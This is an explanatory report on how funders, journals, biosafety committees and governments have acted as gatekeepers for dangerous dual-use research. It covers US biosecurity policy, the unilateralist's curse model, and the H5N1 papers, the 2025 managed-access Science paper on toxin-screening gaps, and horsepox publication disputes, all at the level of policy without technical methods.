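# Journals, funders and conferences as gatekeepers of dangerous research

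## What is a research gatekeeper, and what gives it power?

A research gatekeeper is a person or body whose refusal can stop or delay research, its publication or its distribution. Funding agencies, university safety committees, journal editors, conference organisers and the websites that host papers and code can all act as gatekeepers. They refuse most work because of its quality, cost or fit. In virology, synthetic biology and computer security, they have also refused some work because of the danger that an experiment will go wrong or that someone will use its results to do harm. Machine learning now raises the same worry. Researchers in that field post papers straight to the website arXiv, and companies publish their own work.

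Legal scholars use "gatekeeper" in a related sense, for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers (Kraakman, *Gatekeepers*, 1986). A research gatekeeper likewise has something another person needs and can withhold it, but that person is rarely a wrongdoer. A virologist who studies how a virus spreads usually hopes to prevent disease, and so does the editor who hesitates to publish the findings.

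### Dual-use research and the US categories

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The term "dual-use" comes from arms control, where it describes civilian technology with military applications. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) made the idea central to US policy on biology. The book is usually called the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that produced it. The Federation of American Scientists rates it the most influential document on biosecurity since the September 2001 attacks.

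The committee found that existing biosafety rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms but did not address the misuse of knowledge, which is a matter of biosecurity. According to the Fink report, no national or international body then had the authority or the duty to judge, before an experiment began, whether its risks and potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

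The committee proposed several layers of review. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", broadly those that would do one of the following: defeat a vaccine, confer resistance to drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, increase its spread, change its range of hosts, help it escape detection or turn it into a weapon. Local committees that already reviewed genetic engineering would look at such proposals first and pass hard cases to an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Some cases might then go to the NIH director to approve or deny. Journals would govern themselves. A new national board would advise scientists, editors and officials. The government later created this board as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

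The NSABB helped to establish the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). The first US policy under that name dates from March 2012. Georgia Tech's *Dual Use Research of Concern* reproduces a definition of DURC as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A 2024 revision, quoted in UCF's *Category 1* (2025), replaced direct misapplication with misapplication after "no, or only minor, modification". Much of microbiology is dual-use in some sense, and the DURC label was an attempt to identify the small part that could readily be misused to cause harm.

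Gain-of-function research is a looser term. It covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and Gillum and colleagues note that this includes routine techniques for finding out what genes do. The dispute is over experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Defenders say that, under strict precautions, this work yields insight into viral evolution and vaccines. Critics answer that no precaution fully allows for human error in a high-containment laboratory, and that safer substitutes could deliver many of the same benefits. Virologists reply that substitutes often do not behave like the virus in question.

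*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC policies. It is dated 20 July 2026 and was released publicly eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its main category is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Six of the Fink report's seven classes are recognisable in the list, and the additions include the re-creation of eradicated or extinct agents. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, only after a special review.

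### One experiment, from proposal to reuse

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to know whether an animal virus could adapt to people. Under the 2026 policy, the virologist is the first person who can say no, and must attest in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the institutional review entity, a university panel of at least five experts, helps analyze the risks and benefits. A designated official certifies the application. If the funding agency is considering an award, it sends the file to a single national review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers reported nothing of concern.

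For now the answer would be simpler, because an earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work stays in force until the new system exists. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

After winning the grant, the virologist needs approval from the institutional biosafety committee, the university panel that reviews certain experiments before they start. About 400 US institutions had one when the Fink report appeared. During the laboratory work, the virologist becomes the gatekeeper again. If unexpected results mean the work may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. The penalty for failing to recognise and report this can include loss of the grant and up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

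The manuscript then goes to peer review, where editors can reject it. In its policy, the U.S. Government only invites them to consider stricter scrutiny than usual. A journal, a preprint server (a site for papers that have not gone through peer review) or a data archive can then decline to host the result. Another laboratory that wants to repeat the experiment faces review by its own funders and biosafety committee. If the organism is on the government's list of "select agents", the laboratory must also be registered. A reader who wants only the information faces no further check once the paper is online.

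Information can also escape before a journal sees a manuscript. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from the board's 2007 framework, lists where this can happen: conversations with collaborators, draft applications that colleagues read, public notices of awards, departmental seminars and conference posters. For this reason the Fink committee wanted review to begin with the biosafety committees. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) likewise found early intervention more appropriate, and probably more effective, than intervention at publication. But a gatekeeper who reviews research early has to rely on a prediction of what the experiment will show.

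### Why a few bodies can matter in a large field

The Fink report counted well over 10,000 life sciences journals, and more than 490,000 peer-reviewed biomedical articles in 2001. Restraint that depends on everyone's agreement is hard to achieve among so many people, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why with a simple model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

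Suppose that publishing a certain result would do more harm than good, and that N researchers are each able to publish it. Each one estimates the value of publication with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the probability that any one of them wrongly sees a net benefit, the probability that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of publishing a result is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in researchers' estimates. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each researcher has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication worthwhile. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four researchers and about 97% with twenty. None of them has to be selfish or careless for the result to be published, because the most optimistic one can publish it alone.

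A gatekeeper changes how many people's errors can cause a mistaken release. If all twenty researchers need the consent of one funder, and that funder judges no better than they do, the probability of a mistaken release falls back to 16%. If there are twenty funders and consent from any one is enough, it rises back to 97%. A few bodies can therefore prevent a release without thousands of researchers having to agree, but only if the work has to pass through a chokepoint, a stage that most work in the field must go through and that few bodies control. The Fink committee warned that limits on American researchers alone would give little protection, because the skills and materials were available around the world.

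*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that uses mathematics from a 1998 paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, argues that the model is too pessimistic because naive reliance on one's own estimate is not an equilibrium for rational people. Someone who notices that nobody else has published should take that as evidence against publishing and become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such a correction is possible and calculate how large it should be. Each researcher would need to know roughly how many others are in the same position and expect them to reason in the same way. The 2017 National Academies committee found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity, so it would be unwise to rely on them to make this correction.

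### Five conditions

A gatekeeper's power to restrain dangerous research depends on more than its place in the process. The five-condition test below is new to this report and has no official standing. An invented case illustrates each condition.

1. The gatekeeper controls something researchers need. A foundation owns the only laboratory in the country secure enough for a certain virus, and it ends a project by refusing bench space.

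2. It sees the work in time. An editor rejects a hazardous manuscript a month after its author explained the whole method at an open conference.

3. It has authority to refuse. An advisory panel urges a university to cancel an experiment, the university thanks the panel, and the work begins the following Monday. The NSABB is in this position, since it has no legal power to restrict the spread of information. The government itself has less power than one might suppose. According to the 2017 National Academies findings, the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly limits its ability to restrict the communication of research that it did not fund.

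4. Researchers have no easy substitute. A conference turns down a paper on defeating a common door lock, and the author presents it at a rival conference in the spring. Taking refused work elsewhere in this way is called venue shopping, and in ordinary publishing it usually succeeds. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 articles that one medical journal had rejected. Of these, 243 (73%) later came out, in 84 different journals. Those were everyday rejections, so a paper that alarmed its first editor might fare worse at the next journal. Still, one journal's refusal settles very little.

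5. It has a reason to refuse because of danger, and not only because of quality or commercial interest. A company keeps a hazardous method secret until its patent comes through, then publishes everything. Scientific editors have no such commercial motive, but their habits and training point towards judging merit. In 2017 the National Academies committee found no consistent policy on DURC across journals, and no systematic way for editors to get advice from government experts.

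The conditions are matters of degree, and few bodies meet them all. A biosafety committee sees a proposal early and can withhold approval, but it has traditionally dealt with accidents rather than misuse. The NSABB focuses entirely on misuse but cannot forbid anything.

### What a refusal does

Few refusals end a project. The NSABB tools describe the decision about communicating a result as "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one" and group the options by content, timing and distribution.

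A gatekeeper has its fullest effect when it stops research, so that the experiment does not take place or the result stays private. A delay changes only when the result appears. The rejected medical articles that were later published elsewhere appeared on average 8.8 months after those the first journal had accepted. A delay of that length does little good by itself, but it can do a lot if something happens in the interval, such as the arrival of a vaccine or a software fix. For this reason, the NSABB advised that any deferral should run to a clearly defined endpoint.

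Removing details from a paper allows the finding to be published without the part that would help someone misuse it. This idea was central to the later dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. It works only if the finding can be separated from those details. If a paper's scientific value lies in its method, removing the method removes most of that value, and other scientists can no longer check the work.

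Gatekeepers can set conditions on work they allow to go ahead. A funder may require a different organism, tighter security or yearly inspections. Publication can also be conditional. Under managed access, only vetted applicants receive the hazardous details, so somebody has to decide who qualifies and run the vetting for years. The NSABB said that limiting distribution was not a realistic option for most scientific journals.

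### The objection that gatekeepers suppress good work

A body with the power to stop dangerous research can also stop research that is useful, unconventional or embarrassing to the people in charge. The unilateralist model supports this worry. Armstrong (2016), replying to Bostrom and colleagues, pointed out that when many actors can each block a project, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone, so each should raise its estimate of the project's benefit. Adding gates lets fewer harmful projects through but blocks more good ones. On the earlier figures, a project one standard deviation better than nothing would fail about half the time if four independent reviewers each had to approve it.

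The Fink committee judged that vague restrictions could frighten scientists away from biodefence research, and that this was a greater risk at the time than accidentally publishing something dangerous. The 2017 committee thought that DURC policies might be constraining some work on listed pathogens more than security required. It also noted that open publication can alert others to a threat and help them prepare defences.

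There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns quality. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) summarises a study by Siler, Lee and Bero of manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, where editors and reviewers generally chose well but rejected many articles that were later highly cited. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture of editors, reporting that rejected manuscripts went on to receive only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Rejection itself may have reduced the readership of some of those papers. Neither result shows how well anyone judges danger, and citation counts do not show whether a rejection spared an institution embarrassment.

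Supporting the objection in the case of dangerous research would require tracking projects refused as too risky for long enough to learn whether others did the same work elsewhere, with good results and no harm. The evidence would be stronger if refusals fell most heavily on findings that embarrassed the gatekeeper or its sponsors. The 2017 committee knew of only a few cases in which anyone had reviewed a publication in detail or restricted it for biosecurity reasons, which counts against large-scale suppression at the publication stage. It does not show how many experiments scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal. Even a rough measure of that would require comparing proposals before and after a rule changed, both in the affected field and in a similar field that the rule did not cover.

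## What did journal editors do with the H5N1 bird flu papers?

Journal editors had promised to act as gatekeepers for dangerous research more than eight years before they received the H5N1 papers. On 9 January 2003, publishers, scientists, security experts and government officials met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington to discuss whether published biology could help terrorists. A group of editors met separately the next day with some scientists and officials. Their meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), whose 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

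They agreed that an editor might occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, and that such a paper "should be modified, or not be published". They did not explain how to recognise one. Nearly all of them believed that some information was too risky to publish, but they admitted that they could not list or define it. They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, which conflicts with withholding risky information whenever the dangerous part of a paper is its method.

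The statement was voluntary, and some people saw it as a pre-emptive strike against heavy-handed regulation, according to Hagmann in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist who signed the statement, gave a similar account years later in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, recalling a sense among scientists that the government would censor research if they did nothing themselves. When the government wanted to limit the spread of fundamental research results, its policy was to classify them, as Shea (2003) told Congress in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. Editors decided whether to publish unclassified work, and from 2004 the NSABB could advise them.

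The board's chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told Scientific American in January 2012 that the government had asked the board to review only six papers since its creation. Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and the board asked only that the authors spell out the public health benefits.

### Two manuscripts and a request for cuts

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two NIH-funded groups investigated, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University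 of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each produced a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as a stand-in for humans.

Fouchier announced his result in September 2011, in a keynote lecture at a conference in Malta, but did not give complete details. At about the same time, his group submitted its manuscript to *Science*. Kawaoka's group sent its paper to *Nature*. Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes the remark in its account of the alarmed press coverage that followed.

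Accounts differ on how the manuscripts reached the NSABB. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* credits the editors with recognising the danger and asking the board for its opinion. Fouchier and colleagues recalled that *Science* carried out its own biosecurity review and that the manuscript went to the board independently. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which then asked the board for advice. Her account fits the board's rules, which allowed it to evaluate a project only at the department's request. The editors therefore could not start a federal review themselves, though they may well have spotted the problem first.

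The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the work and their safety precautions. The authors received this advice on 1 December 2011, and NIH announced it on 20 December. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement, in which NIH called the recommendations non-binding. Board members knew of no precedent for the recommendations in the life sciences.

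The editors agreed in principle to the cuts but did not fully commit to them. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said that his journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan for giving the omitted information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell of *Nature*, who had signed the 2003 statement, said that researchers must be able to get the full details and that his journal was discussing how to arrange this. CIDRAP News reported both replies in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). It also reported that Fouchier's group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper and had already sent *Science* a new version, while the University of Wisconsin expected to work with *Nature* on an acceptable manuscript. At the end of 2011, the journals were waiting for the government's plan.

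### Why nobody could distribute the missing details

NIH said in December that the government was working on a secure way to share the details. No such system existed yet. About five years earlier, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his collaborators had studied a scenario much like the H5N1 experiments and concluded that the government would have to build a system for passing sensitive results to vetted users. Steinbruner told Scientific American that they had informed the NSABB, to no effect. Keim said that distributing sensitive information was "not our job" and might fall to HHS.

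Fouchier and his co-authors listed those who needed the details. They named the public health services of 16 countries and territories where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, among them China, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Vietnam. They also included international reference laboratories, companies developing tests, vaccines and drugs, and research groups that might otherwise create a dangerous variant without knowing it. Details shared that widely would have been hard to keep secret, but a shorter list would have excluded countries whose virus samples flu research depends on.

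The research also raised a diplomatic problem. In 2011 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. On 30 December the WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this framework. Fouchier and colleagues thought that withholding the results from countries that shared their viruses would be a major step backward.

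The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to look for a practical solution. Under tight security, they read the full and shortened versions of both papers. They discussed who would qualify to receive the details, which organisation would decide, how to send the information safely and whether recipients could keep it confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly because the national and international laws involved were too complex. Some participants said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts anyway, because the methods were not new. The group advised publishing the papers in full, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its biosafety.

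Butler pointed out in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that most of the participants were flu researchers. The two lead authors presented their own case. The Science Media Centre quotes John McCauley, who directed a WHO influenza centre in London, as saying that editors or deputy editors of the journals also attended, along with Keim and the head of the NIH institute that had funded the research. The WHO had told the meeting not to debate the wider issues. The meeting's preference for openness therefore carries limited weight as a judgement of risk. The practical objection is much stronger, because it holds regardless of who raised it and because the US government had no working system to offer in reply. David Fidler, an international law expert at Indiana University, noted at the time that the meeting had not ended the deadlock, since Keim and the US representatives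 still opposed full publication.

### Why the NSABB reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

Its written findings give several reasons. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They interpreted the clarified data as showing that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had made the results look more useful for monitoring outbreaks. Members also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information valuable to public health and would cooperate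 less. During the meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), in which it promised to review such projects earlier.

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority's reading of Fouchier's data. They thought his modified virus appeared to be as harmful as the strain it came from, and that the paper would soon help someone misuse the research. Kawaoka's work worried them less because it involved less virulent strains, which is why the two votes differed so much.

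Others explained the board's reversal differently. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Kawaoka attributed it to the board's better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought nobody should have funded the experiments, called the reversal a practical decision. Much of the information was already public, he said, and the rest would probably have leaked.

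Both explanations are plausible. The board had new evidence, but it had also lost the option it preferred in December. Without a way to share the details selectively, it had to choose between publishing them for everyone and withholding them from people who might use them to prepare for a pandemic. In the same findings, the board urged the government to build a system for controlled access quickly, because it expected more results soon that should not be published widely.

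### Publication, the Dutch licence and the research pause

On 20 April 2012, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the HHS secretary had accepted the board's advice and told the journals. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May.

Fouchier's paper also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Before the March meeting, Ehrlich records, the government had invoked European export-control law, which covers sensitive technology as well as goods. Dutch officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether scientists need permission to publish such work. Unlike the NSABB,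 the Dutch government claimed a legal power to refuse permission, but it delayed the paper by a few weeks at most.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on some experiments, but not on publishing papers. They would do no research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause too. The Geneva meeting asked for it to continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and it lasted about a year. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three leading flu researchers argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming work and that others were close, and 40 scientists then jointly declared the pause over in January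 2013.

The pause held back experiments during that year, which no editor had tried to do. But it bound only the researchers who agreed to it, and they decided when it ended. Both papers came out during the pause, so a laboratory that had not joined could read the methods before the signatories resumed work.

### The arguments for cutting and for publishing

In an article published in January 2012, members of the NSABB argued for removing details from the papers because they judged the potential harm to be unusually large. They asked whether the results could help someone cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They thought that the general finding was enough to alert governments, and that the methods would mainly help someone who wanted to copy the virus. The board also feared that a detailed paper might encourage more laboratories to take up the work, which would make accidents more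 likely.

Keim told CIDRAP News that the aim of withholding the details was to give vaccine and drug developers a head start. He did not claim that the details would stay secret forever, and compared them with the design of nuclear weapons, which also got out eventually. He called the board's advice a request for postponement and denied that it was censorship.

Fouchier's group replied that it had used no new methods and that other virologists could design similar experiments without reading its paper. The Geneva meeting agreed that the methods were already in wide use. This weakens the case for cuts, but opponents of publication could answer that tested results save time even for someone who could have produced them alone. Keim's argument needed only a delay, but it depended on vaccine and drug developers receiving the details during that delay, and nobody had arranged this.

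Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would help surveillance, the monitoring of viruses in birds and other animals. If health officials knew which genetic changes to look for, they could react sooner when one appeared on a farm. Terry Devitt, a spokesman for Kawaoka's university, said the same experiment was going on in nature. Alberts thought knowledge of the virus could be essential for developing treatments.

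The NSABB's dissenters doubted that any of this would help soon. They argued that viruses in the wild might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials watching for the published genetic changes might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Even the majority wrote that the benefits needed more research. The strongest public health argument for publishing therefore rested on a prediction, as did the board's fear of misuse.

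Fouchier and colleagues also wrote that biosecurity experts lean towards accepting no risk, while specialists in infectious disease will accept a little for a large benefit to health. They doubted that the two groups could ever agree, and argued that nature was a worse threat than any terrorist. That comparison gives some reason to study flu, but it does not settle whether a journal should publish the method, because a natural pandemic remains possible either way.

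Some critics thought the dispute came too late. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton University, said the time to act was when scientists applied for grants. Ehrlich, who sat on the board, reached the same conclusion. She wrote that the experiments plainly belonged to the classes of concern that the Fink report had listed in 2004, and that funders and researchers should have raised the issue at the design stage.

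### Restraint or delay?

The editors of *Science* and *Nature* controlled less of the outcome than the publicity suggested. They decided to take the security concerns seriously, to hold the papers while others deliberated, and to cut details only if legitimate researchers could still get access to them. The US government sought the NSABB's advice, endorsed both of its opposing recommendations and failed to set up a system for giving researchers that access. The Dutch government decided on the export licence. The authors chose to announce the work in Malta, revise their manuscripts and suspend their experiments.

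The journals published both papers late, but with the methods and data that the board had wanted to remove. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March 2012 as the planned publication date. Kawaoka's paper came out one to two months after that, and Fouchier's about three.

The extra months gave the board time to examine clearer data and the United States time to adopt its first DURC policy before the papers appeared. They did not give vaccine developers the protected head start Keim had hoped for.

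The editors met two of the five conditions for an effective gatekeeper fairly well. They had the authority to refuse the papers, and they treated the danger as a serious reason to do so. They did less well on timing, because Fouchier had already spoken in public and, according to Ebright, many flu researchers had seen the manuscripts before the Geneva meeting. The authors could also have looked for another outlet, although neither group did. The government withdrew its request before either journal had to choose between openness and security, so it is uncertain how firmly the editors would have held out.

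### Managed access for the 2025 *Science* paper

Thirteen years later, *Science* tried the arrangement that the H5N1 papers had lacked. On 2 October 2025 it published a paper on the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers from Microsoft and other organisations had found in 2023 that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that the software missed. They worked quietly with the companies to repair the software before publishing. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, as The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) points out.

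The authors left sensitive material out of the manuscript they sent to *Science*. According to The Tech, the journal rejected it because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gives a milder account in a Microsoft Research podcast, saying that the reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. In both accounts, the journal pressed for more disclosure, which reflects the conflict in the 2003 statement between making papers reproducible and making them safe.

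*Science* accepted a compromise. The published paper contains much more than the December 2024 preprint, but the most sensitive data and the code are available only on application. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the scheme, and a committee reviews requests. Horvitz provided an endowment so that the vetting can continue indefinitely. This was the first time *Science* had used tiered access.

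The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers by how much it might help someone with bad intentions:

- the altered protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the computer code that produced them

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says in the podcast that her team modelled the vetting on the checks that DNA companies already make on their customers. Applicants need a link to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Alexanian expects most genuine researchers to meet these requirements. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down a list of reasons, which they can challenge.

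This scheme answers several of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not resolve. An organisation with funding and published criteria is now willing to decide who qualifies, and a journal accepts the result as a proper scientific paper. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, treat the scheme as part of a wider movement towards tiered access in biology. They also cite a less strict precedent from flu research, a database of virus genomes whose users must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

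The 2025 case was easier than H5N1 in important ways, however. The companies had repaired their software before the paper came out, whereas nobody can make the human population immune to a new flu virus in a few weeks. The people who most needed the data were a fairly small group of screening specialists. No treaty-like bargain over virus samples was at stake, and the researchers had kept the sensitive parts to a limited circle from the start. The arrangement was still slow. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who worked on the study, recalls that the companies fixed the problem within a week or two, but that deciding what to publish and how took a year and a half to two years. Some of that work will not need repeating, and IBBIS is already discussing similar schemes with other researchers.

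Managed access also protects only what outsiders cannot easily recreate. The researchers built their system from openly available tools, so a capable person could assemble something similar without applying for access. Alexanian claims only that handing over the finished data and code might make harmful work easier. An approved applicant could still pass the files on.

For a future H5N1 paper, IBBIS or a body like it would have to vet government laboratories in many countries, including some that the United States regards as hostile, during a possible emergency. A private non-profit can write fair criteria for vetting them, but it cannot override export laws or compel a health ministry to keep a secret. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes that governments and research funders, among others, restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. That would add some of the legal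 authority that IBBIS lacks, but governments would still have to agree on which foreign laboratories to trust.

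## Why did the horsepox paper appear after other journals had rejected it?

The horsepox paper appeared because one journal's rejection doesn't prevent another from publishing. Two journals had rejected it by July 2017. *PLOS ONE* then published it in January 2018, after a committee at the publisher judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The US government had asked journals to hold back the H5N1 papers, but no government made such a request about the horsepox paper, so each journal decided alone.

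### The project at the University of Alberta

Horsepox is a horse virus, probably extinct in the wild, that does not make people ill, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980, and hardly anyone is now immune. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold variola, and they need permission from a WHO committee to do research on it. A published method for building horsepox from purchased DNA therefore raised fears that someone could make variola the same way.

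David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had sat on that WHO committee since 2001. He had long warned it that someone could build a poxvirus from synthetic DNA, and *A Pox on Us All* (Kushner, 2019) describes his frustration that nobody acted. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix Pharmaceuticals in New York, wanted horsepox because he thought it might make a safer smallpox vaccine, and he offered Evans's laboratory $200,000 to try to synthesize it. Evans and his research associate Ryan Noyce had infectious virus by the summer of 2016.

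NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) found that the researchers might not have needed to synthesise the horsepox virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample, which Evans had tracked down in 2014. He told NPR the CDC would have supplied it for research, but he feared a forgotten restriction might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. The published paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Lederman said he did not learn of the sample until February 2017 and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus had he known.

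The university's biosafety office approved the project. Nobody asked the WHO committee for approval, although Evans had told another WHO group in 2015 that he was discussing a contract to synthesise a pox virus. He told the committee about the finished virus in November 2016, in a late addition to its annual meeting. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending for the first time, called the project "a unilateral act".

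American rules on dual-use research did not apply either. *Risky Business*, a statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, points out that the funding was private, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not on the US list of agents. (The 2026 US policy names the re-creation of extinct agents.) By the time a journal editor saw the manuscript, no funder or government had examined the project specifically for how others might use the method.

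### Two refusals and an acceptance

The reasons for the two refusals are only partly clear. NPR reports that a couple of journals did not want the manuscript and that at least one noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns, but gives no reason for the other. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* that other journals had refused it at least partly because of biosecurity.

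The evidence supports one refusal of the horsepox paper in which danger played some part, and perhaps two, but it does not show that two journals found the paper too dangerous to publish. An editor who rejects a paper as insufficiently novel has not judged its danger, and another journal may reasonably accept it because the work is sound. An editor who mentions biosecurity may mean only that the paper would be troublesome to handle.

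Evans was unsure how much to disclose. In July 2017, before the next submission, he said he did not want to include detailed instructions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*. Lederman had commercial reasons to publish. He told NPR that Tonix could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing, and that a patent application would make the work public anyway.

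PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, sent the manuscript to its Dual-Use Research Committee, which reviews papers that others might misuse. The chair, Grant McFadden of Arizona State University, was a poxvirus expert who served on the WHO smallpox committee and knew Evans well. About six others took part, including Ronald Atlas, who had signed the editors' 2003 statement on security. They discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They did not consult outside security experts, because McFadden thought the committee had enough expertise.

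The committee unanimously supported publication. According to PLOS's statement, the members concluded that the study used known methods and gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". They also thought the study's benefits, especially for vaccine development, outweighed the risks.

Several outsiders had written to PLOS asking it not to publish. One of them asked whether the journal could hold back some details while a wider discussion took place. Atlas did not see the letters until a few days before publication, and he doubted that they would have changed his mind.

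Arturo Casadevall, editor-in-chief of the journal *mBio*, told NPR that editors who know the science cannot necessarily judge how others might misuse it. In a field as small as poxvirus research, the people best able to assess a method usually know its inventor. That is a good reason to bring in someone from outside, though it does not show that McFadden's acquaintance with Evans affected the decision. PLOS did not publish the committee's deliberations, so critics could not tell how carefully the committee had weighed the risks.

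### Did the paper add anything new?

Evans told CIDRAP (*Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*) that his team had described nothing "that isn't well-known in the field". Whether he was right depends on whether he meant the fact that someone could build a poxvirus, the individual techniques, or a complete account of how to do it.

Experts already accepted that synthesizing a poxvirus was possible. According to a WHO report, the World Health Assembly was treating the synthesis of variola as feasible in May 2016, before Evans announced his result. In CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion*, the microbiologist Paul Duprex said the work should surprise no one. Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair who had wanted to postpone the H5N1 details, thought a government could do the same but nobody could do it in a garage.

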